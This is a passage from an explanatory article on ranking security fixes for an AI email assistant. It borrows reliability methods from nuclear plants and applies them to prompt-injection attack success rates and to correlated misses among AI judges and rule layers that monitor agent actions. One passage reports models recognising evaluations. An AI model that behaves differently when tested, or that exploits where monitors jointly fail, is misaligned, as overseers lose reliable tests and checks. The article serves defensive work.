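Multiplying Birnbaum importance by the expected improvement avoids this problem. The product is 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.056 for the outbound block as first described, and 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.015 for the tool review. These match the marginal reductions in the first table because the product equals the marginal reduction exactly for any single fix. A control with high Birnbaum importance can still be a poor choice to fix if its chance of failure is already too low to fall much further.

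### How US nuclear plants use the measures

The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) is a rule that lets plant operators sort equipment by its importance to safety and relax some special requirements for the less important items. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association known as NEI, wrote a method for the sorting, which the NRC accepted in a trial regulatory guide. Under this method, a component is a candidate for the important class if it meets any one of three criteria:

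- Its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005, or half a percent of the risk.
- Its risk achievement worth is above 2.
- It belongs to a group that could fail together for a shared reason, and the group's risk achievement worth is above 20.

NEI gives the example of a valve that can fail in six ways, three of them together with other valves. None of the six reaches the half-percent threshold alone, but they add up to 1.08%, so the valve meets the first criterion. Its own risk achievement worth is only 1.7, but the value for all three valves in its group failing together is 54, so the valve also meets the third criterion.

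These thresholds would be useless for the company with the AI assistant. A power plant has thousands of components, so half a percent of the risk is a lot for one of them. The company has only six controls, and even the least important accounts for 22%. It can still use the measures to rank its controls.

The plant method also guards against a cautious estimate of one risk hiding other problems. Deliberately overstating the risk from flooding, for example, reduces the share of the total that comes from everything unrelated to floods, which can push those items below the threshold. NEI therefore tells operators to calculate the measures twice in such cases, with and without the dominant risk. In the company's example, if it entered the planted-instruction route as 0.5 instead of 0.05 to be safe, the staff login's share of the risk would fall from 22% to under 4%, even though fixing the login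 would still remove 0.016.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had reservations about importance measures before the rule existed. Its *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) recommends calculating how each option changes the risk of an accident wherever possible, and using importance measures as a substitute where that is difficult. The committee called the choice of thresholds somewhat arbitrary. Some plants required a component to exceed both thresholds, 0.005 and 2, unless one of its figures was very high. NEI's valve would fail that test on its individual figures.

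The committee also objected that the measures rate one item at a time, when a group can matter more than any of its members. The input filter and the outbound block each have a risk achievement worth below 2, but if both stopped working, the total risk would rise to 0.26, almost three times its present level. That could easily happen if the same outside service ran both. A team that can estimate the effects of its fixes, as in the example, has good reason to follow the committee's advice and calculate the reductions directly. Risk achievement worth is still useful for checking what the company could lose through neglect.

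### Attackers who try again

We have assumed so far that attackers make only one attempt on each route. In practice, an attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one try succeeds | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
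| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If an attacker has 1,000 tries and needs only one success to do the harm, halving the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% barely lowers the chance of a break-in. Limiting the attacker to 10 tries lowers that chance to 9.6%, even with the miss rate still at 1%. To get a similar result while allowing 1,000 tries, engineers would have to cut the miss rate to 0.01%, a hundredth of its original level.

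The conclusion is different if every success does additional harm, for example because each one exposes a different customer. Halving the miss rate then lowers the expected number of successes in 1,000 tries from 10 to 5, so the fix prevents half the harm. A team has to decide which case it is in before it can say how much harm a fix prevents.

Repeated attempts can also reverse the earlier result that fixes on the same route make each other less valuable. Suppose an attacker sends the assistant 100 planted instructions and the first leak exposes everything. At the present leak probability of 0.05 per try, the attacker has a 99.4% chance of success. The filter fix alone lowers that to 92%, a drop of 7 percentage points. If the outbound fix is already in place, the chance is 63%, and the filter fix lowers it to 39%, a drop of 24 points. Fixing the model refusal as well lowers it to 22%. A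 team that judged each fix separately might reject the filter fix as nearly worthless, although it is valuable in combination with the others.

An alarm can limit the number of tries without a fixed cap. If each failed try has a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked, then an attacker with a 1% chance per try succeeds before being blocked about 9% of the time, roughly the same as with a limit of 10 tries. This assumes the company can recognise the attacker, which is hard when emails can come from many addresses. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises it, so a limit on each account would not help much.

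### What happens in tests with many tries

Real attempts are neither equally likely to succeed nor independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong planted instruction succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time. At least one succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred. If every attempt independently had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

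Differences between situations would explain the shortfall. Suppose a safeguard misses 1% of attacks on average because attacks succeed 10% of the time in a tenth of situations and never in the rest. An attacker with 1,000 tries in one randomly chosen situation would then get through about 10% of the time, not the 99.996% expected if each try independently had a 1% chance. Extra tries help only in the weak situations, so a team that could identify those would know where to focus its fixes.

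Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports the model's safety tests, gives results by try and by situation. On a fixed collection of known attacks, the chance of success was 0.1% for one try, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. In a harder test, the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that it had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 tries at each. Anthropic reports the results with and without its probes, an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material for planted instructions:

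| Attacker | Probes | Successful tries | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The probes reduced the share of successful tries by about 78% against either attacker. However, they kept 13 more scenarios safe through all 200 tries against the original attacker and only two more against the stronger one. A team that looked only at the success rate per try would conclude that the probes were equally useful against both.

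Anthropic says the test deliberately favors the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know their target's details and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair reason not to treat 36 out of 40 as a forecast. However, a limit on attempts counts only those made against the company itself. Gray Swan trained the original attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on newer ones, which shows that practicing elsewhere can help an attacker.

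### Where the failure rates come from

Every figure in these calculations depends on how likely each control is to fail, and a company's own logs are a poor source for that. A filter's log lists the attacks it caught, but the ones it missed look like ordinary email. To estimate the misses, the company has to send test attacks or trace confirmed leaks back to the controls that failed. It can test the tool review with harmless fake add-ons and check the record permissions by counting the accounts that can open each file.

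Published tests of AI models can save some of this work, but their results depend on the attacks used. In Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, the choice of test changes which product looks weaker, and therefore where a developer would add a safeguard. With the fixed collection of attacks and fifteen tries, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen and 0.3% of cases where it wrote code. With the trained attackers and no probes, the success rate per try was 0.07% for screen use and 9.26% for coding.

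The setting also affects how often attacks succeed against other models. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but that the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in screen use without extra safeguards. A company whose assistant reads email can't assume either figure applies to that assistant.

A failure rate also describes the whole product, which may include more than the model it is named after. In the coding tests of Fable 5.1, a safeguard against hacking requests passed many of the test requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the probes were off, every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself (369 in the first test and 2,826 in the second). Those requests may have been easier to handle, since they had not triggered the safeguard. Even so,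 training Fable 5.1 to resist planted instructions better would have removed almost none of the risk that the tests measured. It would have been more useful to fix the older model or the rule that sent requests to it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, linked a choice the model made to awareness of being tested in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit. Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit covered general conduct, so it doesn't show that the rates for planted instructions are wrong, but it is a reason to include some tests that look like ordinary work.

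Failure rates are also uncertain when they rest on only a few failures. In the screen-use test, 2 of 2,800 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5, a difference that Anthropic says could be noise. Even if a safeguard has no failures in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the company's input filter missed nothing in 50 tests, its failure rate could still be about 6%. If the company entered zero in its table instead, the whole planted-instruction route would disappear from the total, and fixing the model's refusal would seem to remove no risk.

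## What changes when controls fail together?

A *common-cause failure* happens when several controls fail for the same reason. Two backup pumps that share a power supply both stop if it fails. An input filter and a language model may both miss a planted instruction because it is in a language that neither handles well. In risk assessments of nuclear plants, common-cause failures are the main reason redundant systems become unavailable.

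The worked example has so far assumed that controls fail independently, so their failure chances can be multiplied. The input filter's failure chance is 0.5 and the model's refusal's is 0.2, which gives a joint miss rate (the share of planted instructions that get past both) of 0.1. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

### The worked example with complete overlap

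Suppose an attacker sends 100 planted instructions. The filter misses 50 of them, and the model would obey 20 of the 100. If the controls failed independently, the filter would miss 10 of those 20. If their failures overlapped completely, it would miss all 20. The joint miss rate would then rise from 0.1 to 0.2, doubling the risk from planted instructions from 0.05 to 0.10 and raising the total risk from 0.09 to 0.14.

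Fixing the filter halves its misses to 25. If the overlap stays complete, those 25 still include all 20 instructions that the model follows, so the fix removes no risk. Fixing the model cuts the 20 to 10, which halves the risk from this route, a reduction of 0.05.

| Fix | Risk removed if controls are independent | Risk removed if filter and model overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound block | 0.056 | 0.096 |
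| Model refusal | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Input filter | 0.025 | 0 |
| Staff login | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Tool review | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Record permissions | 0.015 | 0.015 |

When the controls fail together, fixing the filter doesn't reduce the risk at all. A team that assumed the controls fail independently would sensibly have chosen that fix anyway, because under that assumption the filter and model fixes reduce risk equally, and the filter takes two weeks instead of eight.

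The zero depends on which instructions the fix catches. With complete overlap, the model would have refused all 25 of the instructions that the improved filter newly stops. If engineers aimed the fix at the 20 that get past both controls, it could stop them all and remove the whole 0.10. The filter's miss rate falls from 50% to 25% in both cases, so the team can't use that figure to judge how much the fix would help.

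### Describing a partial overlap

Most overlaps are partial. One way to describe them is the correlation φ between the two controls' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With miss rates *p* and *q*, the joint miss rate is:

- *pq* + φ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

For the filter and the model, the joint miss rate is 0.1 + 0.2φ, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a rate of 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.2, at which point the filter misses everything the model misses. The correlation can't go higher because the filter misses far more than the model does, so many of its misses are inputs the model catches. A moderate-looking correlation can therefore mean that the weaker control adds nothing.

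Reliability engineers often use the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also affects identical components. Suppose each of two identical pumps fails 1% of the time and beta is 10%. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 for shared causes plus (0.9 × 0.01)² for separate failures that happen to coincide, or about 0.00108. If all failures were independent, the chance would be 0.0001, less than a tenth of that. Adding a third identical pump would lower the chance of total failure only to about 0.00100, because the shared causes would stop that pump too.

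The beta factor suits identical parts better than it suits AI safeguards. In the worked example with complete overlap, the filter fails every time the model fails, but the model fails in only 40% of the cases where the filter does, so no single beta describes both.

Shared failures are also rare in well-built plants, so engineers have little data to estimate them with. They usually start by grouping components that have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance schedule or environment. The NRC acknowledges that uncertainty in this work can sometimes make the potential for common-cause failure look too high and affect decisions. A team that assumed complete overlap to be cautious could also overestimate shared failures, and abandon a useful filter fix.

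### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random tests and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

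Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

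The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. The researchers concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not say that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

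A repeat with AI programmers found much the same thing. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 predicted. Many agents made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different agent or programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

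Voting still cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure each. Multiplying the individual failure rates would therefore have understated the remaining failures by a factor of about 400.

### AI checks on an agent's actions

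Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same effect in safeguards for AI agents. Each safeguard sees an action an agent proposes, such as running a command, and decides whether to allow it. Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. One safeguard was a rule layer, which compares the text of the action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four were language models used as AI judges. Three were Claude models from Anthropic and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

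The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 bad actions, and the Claude Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have gotten past both. The actual figure was 1.3%, or 7 actions. The Claude Haiku judge also missed 10.5%, so 1.1% would have gotten past both judges if their misses were independent, but 5.2% did, or 29 actions.

To compare such results, Yang calculates how many independent layers would do as well as the real ones. Each imaginary layer has the typical miss rate of the real layers, *g*, which is their geometric mean (for two layers, the square root of the product of their miss rates). The number of equivalent layers is:

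- *n* = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

Both judges have a miss rate of 0.105, so *g* is also 0.105. Their joint miss rate is 0.052, and *n* = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 = 1.32. The second judge therefore counts as about a third of an independent layer.

| Safeguards | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Equivalent layers if overlap were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
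| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Rule layer and Claude Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 1.69 |

The last column is needed because the count exceeds 1 even with complete overlap when the layers have different miss rates. The filter and model in the worked example would score 1.40 with complete overlap, which is higher than the two judges' 1.32, even though the filter would contribute nothing. The bottom two rows are rough estimates because they are based on very few joint misses.

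Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 431 of the bad actions, and it scored only 1.26 when paired with GPT-5.5.

That last figure counts a case as a miss if a judge refers it to a human reviewer, while the figures in the table count it as a catch. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 bad actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the definition. A company with nobody to review the referrals should count them as misses.

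### A better layer that adds nothing

Yang then extended the rule layer with a pack of rules for cloud services. By the stricter definition, this cut the layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught no action that any group of three judges had missed, and all four judges already stopped nearly all the actions it newly caught. Similarly, the filter fix in the worked example catches nothing that the other controls miss when the overlap is complete.

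The original rule layer was far more useful. When Yang added it to three judges, it caught 17 to 28 actions that they had missed, depending on the judges. A fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the bad actions on its own, caught two or three that the judges had missed. A team that ranked these options by their individual miss rates would have preferred the cloud pack to the crude list.

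The rule pack result covers only one set of rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other packs may do better. It still shows that one safeguard's miss rate can fall without lowering the joint miss rate at all.

### How far the results reach

People or language models wrote Yang's test actions for the tests, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. The joint miss rates could be much higher against someone looking for actions that get past both safeguards. Yang also built the rule layer, tuned it on one of the three sets of actions and patched it using another. On the third set, mostly about cloud systems, it missed 46 of 87 bad actions, or 53%.

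The near-perfect match between the rule layer and the prediction also rests on only 7 joint misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's formal test did not establish that the rule layer and the judges were independent. On another research team's set of risky commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rule layer and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

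The judges may miss the same actions because they reason alike, or because some actions are hard for any safeguard to recognise. If the judges reason alike, a team should replace one with another kind of control, but if the actions are hard to recognise, the replacement may miss them too. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how it is measured, and concludes that the data cannot separate the two explanations.

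The same problem arises in the study Yang builds on, which covers seven safeguards against jailbreaks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs that leave out the strongest safeguard. (Yang quotes a wider range, 0.30 to 0.75, from an earlier version.) But two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and no pair was clearly above that level. Allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

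These correlations show that a high correlation is weak evidence of a shared flaw until someone has checked how much of it comes from the test cases. They do not show that the safeguards are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed also made a separate attack for each safeguard, so their correlations show whether the same harmful *requests* get through, but not whether one prompt would get past two safeguards at once.

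### When the less reliable control is the better choice

When controls tend to fail in the same cases, the one with the lowest miss rate may not be the best one to add. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this argument about alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing AI systems not to cause harm. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

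In Yang's figures, the rule layer misses 13.4% on its own and the Haiku judge misses 10.5%. But if a company already has the Claude Opus judge, adding the rule layer leaves 7 joint misses, while adding the Haiku judge leaves 29.

The Haiku judge misses 29 of the 59 bad actions that get past Opus, or 49%, so an independent control would be a better partner for Opus than Haiku only if it missed less than 49% of bad actions. On the cloud actions, the rule layer's miss rate was 53%. Yang compared pairs that included the rule layer with pairs of judges on those actions, and the pairs with the rule layer did clearly better in at most one of twelve comparisons.

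Dung and Mai have no such figures for alignment techniques, but they drew up a table of seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and marked each combination as a weakness, not a weakness or unclear. Training on human feedback and training on feedback from another AI share five weaknesses. Having two AIs debate in front of a judge and editing a model's internal representations share only one, which is that the model may apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations. The paper therefore recommends research on combining these two.

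The marks are the authors' judgements from reading the literature, and they call the analysis exploratory and uncertain. Even if every mark is right, the table doesn't give a joint failure rate, because a shared weakness may almost never matter or may account for most failures. Inferring overlap from how techniques work is also risky, since judges from different companies looked like separate safeguards until Yang measured them. The general argument is sound, but the table is more useful as a list of overlaps to test than as a ranking of what to build.

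### Measuring joint misses

A small test can measure how much a team's own controls overlap. The team has to run the same attacks against each control separately, including attacks that an earlier control would have stopped. Ordinary logs aren't enough, because instructions that the filter blocks never reach the model.

Suppose the company tries 200 planted instructions and gets these invented results:

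| | Model refuses | Model obeys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Filter misses | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The individual miss rates are still 0.5 and 0.2, but the joint miss rate is 32 ÷ 200, or 0.16. The 32 joint misses are 1.6 times the 20 that independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this kind of ratio for a model that writes code and a checker that looks for flaws in that code. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail together. The ratio is about 4.7 for Yang's Haiku and Opus judges, and 0.9 for the rule layer and Opus.

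The company should then use the measured 0.16 in its risk calculation instead of the product, which gives 0.08 for the planted-instruction route. To value a filter fix, engineers can go through the 32 joint misses and estimate how many the improved filter would catch. If they estimate 8, the fix lowers the route's figure by 8 ÷ 200 × 0.5 = 0.02. Once they have a prototype, they can rerun the same attacks and replace the estimate with a count.

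Sorting the attacks by type may reveal why the failures overlap. Suppose half of the 200 instructions are crude and half are subtle. The filter misses 20 of the crude ones, but the model refuses them all. Of the subtle ones, the filter misses 80 and the model obeys 40. If the two controls failed independently on the subtle instructions, both would fail on 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 of them, which is the number observed. The controls would then share no weakness except that both fail more often on subtle instructions. Fixing the filter's crude misses would lower its miss rate from 50% to 40% but prevent no leaks, so the engineers should work on the subtle ones.

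As with a single control's miss rate, the test attacks should resemble those the company expects to face, and a handful of joint misses is too few to give a reliable rate. With 32 joint misses out of 200, the true rate is probably between 11% and 22%. Yang treats results based on five or fewer joint misses only as rough limits. The team should also record which version of each model answered. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but got an older version for 50 of 112 batches of actions, and the change was usually visible only in the log.

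Finally, the company should send the same instructions through the complete system, with dummy customer records, because one control can change what the next one receives. For example, a filter that deletes part of an email changes the text that reaches the model. If the outbound block fails half the time, independently of the other controls, about 16 of the 32 joint misses should end in a leak. If 28 do, the block fails against these attacks much more often than usual, and the company should use the measured 28 in 200 as the chance of a leak by that route.

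## How should cost and engineering time count?

Suppose the company in the worked example can spare one engineer for eight weeks. All six fixes would take 25 weeks, so it has to leave most of them out. Mathematicians call choosing among them a *knapsack problem*, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable load without exceeding the weight limit. The weight of a fix is the number of engineer-weeks it takes, and its value is the risk it removes.

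### Different rules, one budget

Of the 64 possible sets of fixes, 17 take eight weeks or less. This table compares the rules on the original failure chances, again assuming that the controls fail independently:

| Rule | Fixes chosen | Weeks | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most risk removed per week, calculated once | Input filter, outbound block | 8 | 0.029 |
| Most risk removed per week, recalculated after each fix | Input filter, staff login, tool review | 7 | 0.034 |
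| Quickest fix first | Input filter, staff login, tool review | 7 | 0.034 |
| Hitting set that takes the fewest weeks | Input filter, staff login, tool review | 7 | 0.034 |
| Most risk removed, recalculated after each fix | Outbound block, staff login | 8 | 0.018 |

The outbound block and staff login are the best of the 17 sets. A rule that ignores cost selects them, but a rule that divides by cost does not, and recalculating makes the second rule's result worse.

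At the start, the filter fix removes 0.0125 per week of work, the outbound block 0.0093 and the staff login 0.008. A team that never recalculates does the filter fix and then the outbound block, which together take exactly eight weeks. But after the filter fix, the outbound block removes only 0.006 per week, so a team that recalculates does the staff login second. The outbound block is then the best remaining fix per week, but it takes six weeks and the team has only four. The team does the tool review instead and has a week left over.

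Large fixes can't be split into parts that each deliver a share of the benefit, so leftover engineering time can go to waste. For example, an outbound block that is two thirds built may stop nothing.

The problem comes and goes with the size of the budget:

| Weeks available | Residual risk, most removed per week | Residual risk, most removed | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
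| 6 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Both rules are recalculated here and skip any fix that no longer fits. With four weeks, both select the filter and the login. With ten weeks, both also select the outbound block.

Choosing the largest reduction first can also go wrong. Suppose the outbound fix took eight weeks and lowered the block's failure chance only to 0.2. It would still reduce risk by 0.042, more than any other single fix, but it would use the whole budget and leave a risk of 0.048. The filter, login and tool review together would leave 0.034 and take seven weeks.

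A computer can solve an ordinary knapsack problem exactly without trying every set. It considers the fixes one at a time and records the best result for each number of weeks:

- best(*k*, *w*) = the larger of best(*k* − 1, *w*) and best(*k* − 1, *w* − *cₖ*) + *vₖ*

Here best(*k*, *w*) is the most risk that the first *k* fixes can remove in *w* weeks, *cₖ* is the number of weeks that fix *k* takes, and *vₖ* is the risk it removes. The team either skips fix *k*, or does it and uses the remaining weeks to remove as much risk as possible. For 30 fixes and 50 weeks, this method takes about 1,500 comparisons instead of a billion.

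The method requires that the values of separate fixes can be added together, which isn't true of fixes on the same route. Given the single-fix values from the start, it would choose the filter and the outbound block and predict that together they remove 0.081, leaving 0.009. They actually leave 0.029. The method does no better here than the simple rule, even though it solves the additive version of the problem exactly.

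The company can avoid this by separating controls that share no route. The login and the record permissions affect only the stolen-login route, and the other four controls affect only the assistant. For each group, the company can find the best use of each possible number of weeks, then compare ways of dividing the eight weeks between the two groups. Six weeks on the assistant and two on the login leave 0.014 + 0.004 = 0.018.

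### Diminishing returns

Real backlogs are often too tangled to separate, so it helps to know how badly a simple rule can do. The answer depends on a property called *diminishing returns*, or *submodularity*. It means that a fix never removes more risk when other fixes are already in place than it would have removed without them. If *f*(*A*) is the risk that a set of fixes *A* removes, then for every larger set *B* that contains *A*, and every fix *x* outside *B*:

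- *f*(*A* with *x*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* with *x*) − *f*(*B*)

This is true of the worked example because each fix removes a constant share of the risk left on each route it affects, and other fixes can only reduce that risk. Since this holds for each route, it also holds for their sum.

Fixes can have diminishing returns even if the controls do not fail independently. Each fix stops some of the attacks that currently succeed, but it adds no protection against those that another fix has already stopped. Returns may not diminish if attackers make repeated attempts or move to the weakest route.

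If every fix takes the same time, a team that repeatedly chooses the fix that reduces risk most, recalculating after each one, will remove at least 63% as much risk as the best set would. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978. Suppose there is time for *k* fixes. At each stage, the *k* fixes in the best set would together close the remaining gap between the team's result and the best possible one. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close 1/*k* of that gap alone. The team chooses a fix at least that good each time, so after *k* fixes the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of its original size, which is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%.

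Ranking fixes by risk removed per week has no such guarantee when they take different amounts of time. Suppose a team has eight weeks and two possible fixes, a one-week fix that reduces risk by 0.01 and an eight-week fix that reduces it by 0.05. The small fix removes more risk per week, but if the team does it first, the large one no longer fits, and the team removes only a fifth of the risk it could have. If the small fix removed even less risk but still ranked first, that fraction would be lower.

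A simple precaution is to compare the result with the best single fix that fits the budget and keep whichever removes more. This guarantees about 32% of the best possible reduction. It would help the company if the budget were six weeks, because the outbound block alone removes more than the filter and login. With eight weeks it makes no difference, because the outbound block alone leaves 0.034, the same as the three quick fixes.

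A stronger precaution is to try different starting points. The team begins with each fix in turn, then fills the remaining time with the fixes that remove the most risk per week. Starting with the outbound block leaves two weeks, which are best spent on the login, and this gives the best set. None of the other five starting points brings the remaining risk below 0.034. Maxim Sviridenko proved in 2004 that trying every starting set of up to three fixes restores the 63% guarantee. A backlog of 30 fixes has 4,525 such sets, which a computer can check almost instantly.

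These guarantees apply to the risk removed, and they can look much weaker when measured by the risk that remains. The best eight-week set removes 0.072 and leaves 0.018. A set that removed only 63% as much risk would leave about 0.045, two and a half times what the best set leaves. For a list as short as the company's, it makes more sense to check all 17 sets.

### Which of the chosen fixes should come first?

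Risk removed per week is a much better rule for ordering fixes the team has already chosen. The scheduling version is called *Smith's rule*, after W. E. Smith, who published it in 1956.

Suppose the current risk is *R*. Fix *a* removes *rₐ* and takes *tₐ* weeks, and fix *b* removes *r_b* and takes *t_b* weeks. Multiplying the risk by the time it lasts gives a total in risk-weeks:

- *a* first: *R* × *tₐ* + (*R* − *rₐ*) × *t_b*
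- *b* first: *R* × *t_b* + (*R* − *r_b*) × *tₐ*

The terms with *R* are the same in both orders. Doing *a* first is better if *rₐ* × *t_b* is larger than *r_b* × *tₐ*, or equivalently if *rₐ* ÷ *tₐ* is larger than *r_b* ÷ *t_b*. If two neighbours on a list are in the wrong order by this rule, swapping them lowers the total.

The outbound block removes 0.0093 per week and the login 0.008, so the outbound block should come first even though it takes three times as long:

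- Outbound block first: 0.09 × 6 + 0.034 × 2 = 0.608
- Staff login first: 0.09 × 2 + 0.074 × 6 = 0.624

Splitting the engineer's time equally between the two is worse than doing them one after the other, in either order. The login would be ready after four weeks instead of two, the outbound block would still take until week eight, and the total would be 0.656.

When fixes share a route, the comparison still works for any two fixes next to each other in the list, as long as the team recalculates their values at that point in the order. But it no longer guarantees the best order for the whole list.

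The choice of fixes matters more than their order. Doing the outbound block first saves 0.016 risk-weeks once. The best set of fixes leaves 0.016 less risk than the three quick fixes, so it saves 0.016 risk-weeks every week after the work ends.

However, the quick fixes are better in the short run. If the company does them in the order filter, login, tool review, it accumulates only 0.491 risk-weeks over the eight weeks, because risk starts to fall after two weeks instead of six. The best set needs a little over seven more weeks to catch up. If the company plans to replace the assistant within about 15 weeks, it should do the quick fixes. If it will have more engineering time after week eight, it can start with the filter and login and still do the outbound block.

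### What a fix costs after the engineers finish

Cost estimates often include only staff time. *Security Countermeasures Selection Using Attack Graphs* (Alhomidi and Reed, 2013) estimates the cost of patching a web server as one hour of an administrator's time. Its computer search for the cheapest set of fixes that blocks every attack route accounts for a fix that works in several places, but the result depends on the accuracy of the cost estimates. *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks* (Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues, 2007) includes the costs of installation, operation, downtime, incompatibility with other systems, and training.

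AI safeguards keep taking up time after they are built, which a software patch may not. Suppose the improved input filter wrongly blocks 1% of the 5,000 legitimate emails that the assistant reads each week, and an employee needs six minutes to deal with each blocked email. That takes five hours a week, or six and a half working weeks a year, which is more than three times as long as the fix took to build. Safeguards also slow the assistant down. A half-second check at every step adds ten seconds to a 20-step task.

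Upkeep can change the ranking. If an engineer spends half a day a week adjusting the filter to new attacks, the fix takes 7.2 engineer-weeks in its first year instead of 2. The risk it removes per week of work falls from 0.0125 to 0.0035. If the other fixes need no upkeep, the filter drops from first to fifth.

A fix can also do damage. Suppose the new tool-review software has a 2% chance of causing an outage, which the company considers half as harmful as a leak. The expected harm is 0.01, two thirds of the 0.015 that the fix removes. If an extra week of testing cut the chance of an outage to 0.4%, the net benefit would rise from 0.005 to 0.013. The net benefit per week of work would nearly double, even counting the extra week.

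### The outages of November 2026

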